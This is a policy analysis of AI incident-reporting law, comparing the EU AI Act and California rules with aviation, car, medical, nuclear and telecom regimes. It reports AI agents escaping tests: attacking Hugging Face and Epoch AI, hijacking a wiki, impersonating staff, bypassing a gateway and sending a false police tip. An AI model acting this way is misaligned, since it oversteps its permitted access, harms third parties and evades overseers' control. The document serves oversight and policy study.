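The wording of the Act seems to support the critics on the research model and the Commission's side on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's involvement would be enough to require a report on this incident, provided that it was serious enough, because the agents worked together and OpenAI could hardly describe one group without the other. On this reading, an escape involving only unreleased models would not have to be reported. Developers test the most dangerous abilities before release, as Küsters points out, so the exemption would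 apply to many of the tests in which an escape could do the most harm.

California's law clearly covers models during training and internal use, but its reporting threshold is so high that an attack by hundreds of agents didn't reach it. OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

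### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq, the Office can now demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request for information, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

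The Commission sent the first requests in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported a few days earlier that the Commission had already sent them. In one set, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

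On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

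Those are the same three subjects as in August, so she may have been describing the earlier requests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that she meant new ones, since it says the AI Office acted on the advice of scientific experts who met on 9 October. According to Hardwareluxx, nobody has revealed whether the Office used simple requests or formal decisions. The Office was still gathering information in October and had not found that either company broke the law.

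OpenAI's other reports show how much the present system depends on a company's own judgement. The company filed an EU incident report about its agents' takeover of DseWiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article says nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it isn't clear which duty or deadline OpenAI thought applied. A Commission spokesperson said such reports must be precise about corrective measures, but wouldn't say when this one had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

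In contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Soares writes that the Act required a report, but Euractiv says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but the published definition doesn't explain the difference.

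The AI Office has opened channels for other people to report problems, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes who can use each one. Anyone can use the complaints tool, but it doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, which include reporting serious incidents. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain about those duties separately. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can use an anonymous whistleblower tool.

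None of these channels would have helped DseWiki's volunteer moderator much, even if they had existed in June. The moderator was neither an OpenAI business customer nor a company insider, and the public complaints tool wouldn't have accepted a complaint that OpenAI had failed to report the incident.

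## Compulsory incident reporting in other industries

Regulators in older industries have mostly replaced vague terms, like "serious" in the EU AI Act, with lists of reportable events and numerical thresholds. They have been less successful at getting companies to report everything or at showing that the reports prevent harm.

The table compares five of these regimes. It leaves out special cases.

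| Regime | Trigger | Main deadlines | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Listed events that may pose a significant risk, including near misses | 72 hours for staff, then 72 hours for the employer | National authority or EU aviation agency | Anonymous totals, at least once a year |
| US automated driving | Crash with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or an injured road user's equivalent, such as a struck pedestrian | Five days | NHTSA, the road safety regulator | Most of each report |
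| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Most of each report |
| US nuclear plants | Listed events | One, four or eight hours by telephone, then 60 days in writing | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Most of each report |
| US telecoms | Outage of at least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | Two hours, then three days and 30 days | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Trends and a few investigations |

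### Pilots and air traffic controllers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) places the first duty to report on individuals rather than companies. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and ground handlers must report an event within 72 hours of learning of it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and should normally send final results within three months.

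The regulation covers events that endangered an aircraft, or could have if left uncorrected, even if nobody was hurt. It therefore includes cases where two aircraft pass too close to each other, as long as the event may represent a significant risk.

Staff who report get substantial protection. The employer must appoint people to handle reports independently, and the national database may not contain names. Neither companies nor authorities may use the reports to assign blame. Employers can't punish staff for what they report, and authorities should not start proceedings over an accidental breach they learned of only from the report. These protections don't cover deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law can override the limit on proceedings, and victims can still sue.

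The public gets much less information. Each country publishes a safety review with totals and trends at least once a year. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers can ask for more detail, but passengers and journalists are not entitled to.

The United States has a well-known voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents alongside its compulsory ones. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

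Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names from reports before adding them to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though accidents and crimes are excluded. The system receives many reports, but they can't show how common a problem is because people choose what to report.

### Crashes of automated cars

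In 2021, NHTSA ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed. It did so because its existing early-warning system for car defects was of little use for tracking these crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that under the older system, companies reported quarterly, didn't identify cars with automated systems, and had to report a death only if somebody claimed that a defect had caused it.

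The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash isn't exempt just because the software handed control back right before impact. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it hasn't checked the facts. This deadline is much harder to delay than the EU's deadline for high-risk AI systems, which depends on the supplier's own findings.

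Until 2025, NHTSA gave companies one day to report the worst crashes and ten days to send an update. Companies complained about having to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, and the agency extended the one-day deadline to five days. A short deadline is of limited use if the regulator isn't ready to act on the report, and NHTSA's follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Most companies also telephoned about notable crashes without waiting for the form.

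NHTSA expects about 110 companies to send 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that each takes about two hours to prepare, for a total labour cost of about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 per report. That is cheap, although an AI agent's trajectory could take much longer to investigate than a car crash.

NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. This saved paperwork, but the absence of a report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

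NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 crash reports that the agency thought Tesla might have sent late, some of them several months after the crash. The agency also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla might never have reported. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). An AI company could have a similar fault, and if it doesn't collect the data, it may not know that it has anything to report.

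Tesla also hid the written accounts of its self-driving crashes. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report but lets companies claim that the written account is confidential. Tesla made that claim for all 17 of its robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, while other operators published their accounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. When Tesla removed the redactions in May 2026, many of the accounts described other drivers hitting a stopped Tesla.

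Two accounts were more embarrassing because a remote human operator had taken control and driven the car into an obstacle, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also describes. A reader who had only the crash count could easily have blamed the software for these crashes and for the collisions that other drivers caused.

The published data can mislead in other ways. NHTSA says some companies classified driver-assistance systems as self-driving systems, or the reverse, in earlier reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla crashes involving driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the order, the public might never have learned that driver assistance was involved in those four. But the count doesn't show that the system had become more dangerous, because the count also depends on how many miles people drove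 with the system and how well Tesla detected crashes.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update. Lawyers hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met California officials on 3 October. Staff had planned to rely on a video to inform officials, but a poor internet connection interfered with it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

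California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a further $500,000 fine.

The rule led Cruise to report the incident on time, but the report was misleading. The full video was much better evidence than Cruise's written account. Similarly, if an AI company's report described an agent's break-in but left out what the agent did afterwards, a regulator would need the full record of the agent's actions to notice the omission.

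### Medical devices

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called for "adverse event reporting", a term used in medicine. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report such deaths, within ten working days, so the FDA doesn't depend entirely on manufacturers.

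Most reports about medical devices go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. But for about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, under an arrangement called alternative summary reporting, and these didn't appear in MAUDE. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that manufacturers had sent about 1.1 million reports this way since 2016. A surgeon searching MAUDE for problems with surgical staplers would have found only 84 reports from 2016, while nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions went into a separate database that wasn't public.

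The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million old reports. The programme was meant to reduce the time FDA staff spent on problems they already understood. That aim was reasonable, but it made the most frequent problem one of the hardest to see, as would a rule requiring AI providers to report only new kinds of anomaly. A separate programme still lets manufacturers summarise many malfunctions, but those summaries are public.

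In 1986, the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and found that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, so the estimate shouldn't be used for today's reporting rate.

Late reporting by manufacturers is better measured. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days, 4.5% in the next five months and 9.1% after that. The remaining reports lacked usable dates. The study couldn't count events that manufacturers never reported, so it measures only part of the shortfall in reporting.

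### Nuclear plants and telephone networks

The operator of a US nuclear plant must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report events such as a shutdown that the plant's safety limits require, and eight for others, such as serious damage to a safety barrier. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.72, sets these deadlines. A companion rule, 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days that gives the cause, the planned repairs and any similar earlier events.

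It makes sense for the NRC to require both a telephone call and a later written report, because it uses the call to respond to an event and the report to learn from it. In 2000, the NRC extended the deadline for written reports from 30 to 60 days and moved some of the less urgent telephone calls to the eight-hour deadline. Like NHTSA, it had decided after years of experience that it was asking for some reports too soon.

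The NRC bases inspectors at every operating plant, and they can notice things that the operator hasn't reported. Even so, its inspector general found in 2011 that operators of more than a quarter of US reactors had failed to report some equipment defects. These defects fell under a different rule from 50.72 and 50.73, but some operators believed they had to report a defect only if it also caused an event listed in one of those two. Companies covered by overlapping AI laws could make the same mistake.

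Telecoms regulators also use a numerical trigger. A telephone company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people for half an hour or 10,000 people for an hour and a half. The company must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, send an initial report within three days and explain the cause within 30 days. Some services and emergency-call facilities have different rules.

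The FCC published phone companies' outage reports in the 1990s but made them confidential in 2004, because it feared that terrorists could use them to find weak points. It later agreed to share them with state agencies, which must also keep them confidential. Industry engineers study the combined data, and the FCC sometimes publishes an investigation of a major failure. Its 2024 report on an AT&T outage traced the failure to a configuration error that blocked more than 92 million calls. But outsiders can't check the confidential reports against outages they have noticed, so they can't tell how many outages the companies fail to report.

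### More reports or less harm

In 2001, Denmark made incident reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected those who reported from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it. Flying can't have become 60 times more dangerous in that time, so nearly all the increase must have come from the kinds of events that controllers had previously not reported. Because the duty and the protection were introduced together, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

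A high reporting rate doesn't always require compulsion. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, even though reporting is mainly voluntary. The FAA's database draws on at least ten sources besides its main one. Air traffic staff contribute 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% that someone else has already submitted. Pilots have little reason to hide a bird strike, because it is easy to recognise and rarely anybody's fault, but an AI company has much more to lose by admitting that its agent broke into a stranger's account.

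Neither figure shows that reporting made anyone safer. Testing that would mean comparing similar companies with and without a duty to report incidents, which is difficult in aviation because the rules usually cover everyone at once and fatal accidents are rare. The best evidence on whether disclosure reduces harm comes from laws that require companies to tell the public or the people affected.

The closest match to an AI disclosure rule is probably the duty to tell people when a company has lost their personal data. US states passed these laws at different times, so researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years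 of data, had found no statistically significant effect. The laws seem to have a real but modest benefit that is hard to detect.

The estimated effect is larger in mining. Since 2010, publicly traded US mining companies have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports and promptly disclose certain dangerous conditions. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines that the rule didn't cover. Injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11% relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. The government already published the same safety records elsewhere, so putting them in front of investors must have caused much of the effect.

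*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied a rule that made larger water suppliers mail their customers a yearly report on water quality. It estimated that the rule reduced violations by suppliers in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These are the largest effects, but they measure violations rather than illness.

In a famous study, Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak just before the grades were introduced had made the later numbers look better by comparison. They found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

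Publication can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons and hospitals in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states and found that doctors and hospitals had begun to avoid sicker patients, whose health outcomes worsened.

Together, these studies make it plausible that an AI disclosure law would reduce harm, perhaps by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent. They give weaker support for confidential reports to a regulator, because in each case the pressure came from customers, investors or the people affected.

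### What the better systems have in common

Several of these systems have a trigger that staff can check without much argument, such as whether an airbag went off or how many telephone lines failed. The US agencies' phrase for AI, "significant uninstructed actions", leaves much more to the company's judgment. NASA's aviation system has no fixed trigger and still collects useful accounts of near misses, because pilots want to send them. A rule for companies that would rather stay silent needs a trigger they can't easily reinterpret.

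Incident reports are also more useful when the recipient understands the technology. NASA's analysts can recognise a dangerous pattern in pilots' accounts, and the NRC's engineers can judge whether a failed valve matters. Customers notified under data breach laws don't need such expertise, since they can cancel a bank card without knowing how the thief got in. Hugging Face could likewise replace stolen credentials without understanding the agents that took them. But a regulator deciding whether other models might do the same would need experts.

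Legal protection for reporting an incident is most useful when people could lose a job or licence by doing so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that learning and punishment often require opposite designs, so few reporting systems do both well. Nuclear reporting is a partial exception. The NRC can penalise operators and most reports are public, but operators who stay silent risk being caught by its resident inspectors. AI regulators have no inspectors stationed at laboratories, so they would have to rely more on staff who come forward. Protection should not extend to a company that files a misleading report, as Cruise did.

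Collecting incident reports does little good if nobody passes on what they contain. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the open valve in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the event, and an engineer at the manufacturer warned that it could happen again, but no clear warning reached the operators of similar plants. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

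The published analysis has to explain what happened, because a ranking alone might lead AI companies to avoid looking for incidents, as the heart surgeons avoided difficult patients. An account of how an agent found and used a password would help other companies check their own systems, even if it did not name the company involved.

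## Who is told, when, and under what protection

A disclosure law has to say who receives which information, because recipients need different details. The carrier needs to know which employee's password the wholesaler's agent used, while other companies can learn from an account that names nobody. The law also has to set deadlines and decide whether anyone may use a candid report against the company that wrote it.

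### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The affected party | The systems, accounts and times, and someone to call | Replace passwords, check its own logs, dispute the company's account |
| A regulator | The cause, the seriousness and the planned repair | Demand records, order changes, impose fines |
| A technical institute, such as NIST | The trajectory and access to the model | Test whether other models do the same |
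| Other developers | The agent's method and the conditions that led to it | Search their own logs and fix the same weakness |
| The public | A plain account of what happened and who was at risk | Stop using a product, press for new rules |

The company should tell the affected party first, because that party can often limit the damage within minutes and can also check the company's account. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to attack the database and impersonated staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one.

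Both organisations published accounts on the same day, although no regulator required it, and Trajectory described its own lapses in supervision. Neely thinks each behaved well because it knew the other would publish, though he admits that two reports are weak evidence. His explanation is plausible, but this incentive works only if the affected party knows what happened.

Companies may tell a regulator less because it can order repairs, much as pilots were wary of the FAA before NASA took over collecting their reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, adds that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. It is therefore better for trajectories to go first to a technical institute than to a regulator.

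Companies shouldn't have to work out which agency needs which document. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim point to a simpler model, the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each report to the right agency.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to share some safety information with each other. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers security holes in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new abilities, but it is unclear how the companies use the agreement. An agent using a stranger's password does not clearly fall under any of those categories.

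The public is often the last to learn of an incident. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose this, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Three clocks

A company can lose time before it detects an event, between detection and the first notice, and between the first notice and a full account. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) separates these delays when discussing the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. Nearly all the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a 72-hour deadline for the first notice would have saved several days at most.

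In the Medicare case, OpenAI took seven or eight weeks to discover the intrusion and another month to tell the Australian government. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave its first notice a day after the alert. The longest delay was the 37 days between that notice and its technical report.

Most legal deadlines start when the company discovers an event, so they don't limit how long discovery takes, and they may lengthen it. At the rate Anthropic found in its review, a million similar runs would contain about 43 problem runs. A company that examined every run might have 43 events to report, while one that examined 5% of them might have two. Both could meet every deadline, but the company that examined fewer runs would spend less and look safer.

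A duty to monitor would remove much of that advantage. The law could require a company whose agents can reach outside systems to scan every run within a week and have a person check each alert within two days. The company should also have to show that its scan works, for example by planting 100 known cases of anomalous behaviour among ordinary runs and reporting how many the scan caught. Otherwise it could comply with a scan that never raises an alert.

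The law could also start the reporting deadline on the day a careful company would have noticed the anomaly. US health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Nobody has yet settled what reasonable diligence means for monitoring AI agents, but a fixed scanning period would give courts a standard for judging it.

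A complaint to the deployer should count as well. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Many people harmed by an agent will likewise complain to a deployer that has never seen the model's training records, so deployers should have to pass serious complaints on.

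### A timetable for one near miss

In a hypothetical near miss, a clerk asks a wholesaler's AI agent to keep a late load of fish cold. The agent finds an old password for the carrier's refrigeration controls and tries to log in. The password has expired, so the login fails and no fish spoils.

| Day | What happens | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The carrier's system rejects the login, and the wholesaler's software saves the trajectory | Nobody |
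| 3 | The wholesaler's weekly scan flags the attempt | The employee on duty |
| 4 | The employee confirms it, stops any deletion of related records and cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox | The wholesaler's managers |
| 5 | The wholesaler identifies the account, the system and the time | The carrier, plus the host and developer, which must keep their records |
| 7 | The wholesaler sends a one-page notice | The regulator |
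| 37 | The wholesaler sends a full account of the cause and the repair | The regulator, with the relevant parts going to the carrier |
| 97 | The wholesaler shows that the repair has held, and the regulator publishes an account without names | Other companies and the public |

In this case, detection takes four days. The carrier is told one day after detection and the regulator three days after detection. The full account follows 30 days after the regulator is first notified. The carrier is told first because it may have other old passwords that still work.

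The notice on day 7 should contain only facts, such as what the agent tried and which records survive. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, warns that the laboratory investigating an incident has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story. The explanation can wait until day 37. By then the wholesaler might have found that the agent tried the old password in 12 of 100 reruns, and in none of 300 after a change to its instructions. The wholesaler should also report that the true rate after the change could still be about 1%.

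Congressman Nathaniel Moran proposed a similar sequence in a bill described in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers of the most capable models would report to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering an event, and add details later. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious events within 48 hours. The bill covers attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, so it can apply even when nobody was harmed. But the seven-day deadline also runs from discovery, and the bill puts no duty on a deployer such as the wholesaler.

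Near misses, such as blocked logins, are too common for any regulator to handle a separate report on each one. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. Companies should report a near miss individually if the blocked action could have caused serious harm, and put the rest in a quarterly summary that the regulator publishes.

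### GovAI's seven recommendations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper for the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara begins by noting that several jurisdictions already required incident reports, yet the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI firms' own announcements. Kara makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in US states and the EU.

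Two of them would widen the duty to report, one to near misses and the other to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second would end the argument over whether EU law covers a research model that escapes from a test. Together, they would probably have made the Hugging Face attack reportable in California.

Two more provisions concern evidence. The law would specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something. Such attribution would have helped DseWiki's moderator. The developer's network gateway could, for example, attach a digital signature to each request an agent sends, which any website could check against a published key. This would identify well-behaved agents and many careless ones, but an agent that gets around the gateway, as OpenAI's did on the way to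 Hugging Face, would send unsigned requests.

The remaining three deal with what happens after a report. Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and a trial of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. Developers would also have to plan repairs, someone would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. EU law currently requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons.

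### Where the proposals conflict

Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. They say it could be compulsory, but report a consensus that companies should not face punishment for near misses they report themselves. GovAI would make the reports compulsory. The two positions are compatible if the law fines companies for hiding near misses but not for the near misses themselves.

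The proposals disagree more deeply about how many systems to build. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and punishment may each need their own system, because they often call for opposite designs. GovAI combines candid reporting, outside investigation and enforced repairs in one package. Companies would find it easier to be candid if the work were split, so that a technical institute received the trajectories and a regulator received the short notice and the repair plan. The institute would need a rule about when it must alert the regulator, and that rule could affect how candid companies are.

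*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the models they use for their own sensitive work, such as writing research code or producing training data. They would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. The priority items include which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, how it plans to respond, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews.

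Quarterly reports fill a gap in any system based on incidents. If a company has reported nothing, a regulator can check its latest quarterly report to see whether it was looking for incidents. But the proposal covers models doing privileged work, which excludes models that are only taking a test. It would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas GovAI explicitly includes evaluations.

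The proposals also differ on secrecy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, because confidentiality makes developers more open. But other developers then couldn't learn from the findings, which is the failure GovAI wants to correct. A reviewer could publish the fault but keep the company's name and internal details confidential for a while.

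Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, and that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining themselves too closely. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can later expose a false claim. That seems optimistic, since Cruise filed a misleading written report anyway.

### Who investigates

Outside evaluators can do good work when companies voluntarily give them access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Four developers later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face investigation, and a company with more to hide could refuse access.

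The NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, is the obvious precedent. It can compel people to hand over evidence, but it can't fine anyone. It lets manufacturers and airlines join its investigations because it needs their engineers, but it bars them from sending lawyers. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate because joining gives them access to what the investigators learn. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed an independent investigation agency for AI, alongside compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

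An agency that investigates AI incidents would need the power to set its own scope, demand trajectories and training records, test the model involved and publish without the company's approval. It would also need enough computing power and staff to read millions of words of agents' messages. It should take only a few cases a year, chosen for what they might teach, including some near misses.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

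A good report states what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information.

Prosecutors may have trouble using a company's disclosure, because the main US computer crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta doubt that this law fits an agent acting by itself. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for these attacks, which probably goes too far, because a civil claim for negligence needs no intent, only a failure to take reasonable care that caused damage. OpenAI's own timeline would be strong evidence for such a claim, since it shows that the company resumed the tests two days after finding agents in control of a server.

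The US administration has sent mixed signals. In October, its AI task force demanded redress for victims and immediate disclosure but specified no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, called for candid dialogue with the companies but also told them, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

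On 12 November the task force discussed legal relief, but accounts differ on who would get it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions relief for operators of critical infrastructure that disclose attacks. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Bloomberg's account, relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, describes agencies limiting liability for 12 months so that AI companies will report. Relief is much easier to justify for a bank that an agent broke into than for the agent's developer.

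The narrowest kind of safe harbour protects only the report. Under a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, for example, nobody may use a company's required report as evidence in a lawsuit, but claimants can still obtain records the company would have had anyway. A regulator can also promise lower fines to companies that report on time. The broadest kind bars lawsuits over the incident itself.

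IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond would not affect victims' rights, but it would have to be very large to influence a company like OpenAI. Bommasani and colleagues want a safe harbour for outside evaluators, who might otherwise fear legal action for testing models.

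The main objection is that a safe harbour shields negligence. If OpenAI's report had brought full immunity, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses from an attack that followed weeks of warnings inside OpenAI. Other developers would have learned that they could ignore alerts as long as they promptly reported the resulting harm. Legal pressure also seems to do some good. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some attorneys general publish these notices, so embarrassment, rather than legal pressure, may explain part of the effect.

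The narrow form of safe harbour mostly avoids the objection, because a victim can still sue and use the original logs. But a company that fears its logs will be used against it may keep fewer of them, as Wei and Heim warn. A safe harbour for reports therefore depends on a separate duty to keep the logs. A company should lose the protection if its report is late or misleading.

Protection alone won't produce many reports. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, but the survey didn't test whether they would actually do so. When US railways got a confidential reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

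### Staff who report when the company does not

If a company does not disclose a problem, its employees may be the only people who can report it. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff for going to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

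That protection has the same gap as the duty to report. An engineer who saw the agents' message board in June and thought the tests should stop would have had a weak claim to protection, because California later decided that even the July attack fell below its reporting threshold. The law should protect anyone who reasonably believes that an event was an incident or a near miss, even if they are wrong. It should also cover contractors and outside testers, who run some of the riskiest evaluations.

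Anonymity gives limited protection to people who report anomalies. If only four people saw an alert, their employer can guess which of them reported it, and Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymous reports are also harder to follow up. A confidential channel, in which the authority knows who made the report but the company doesn't, seems better in most cases.

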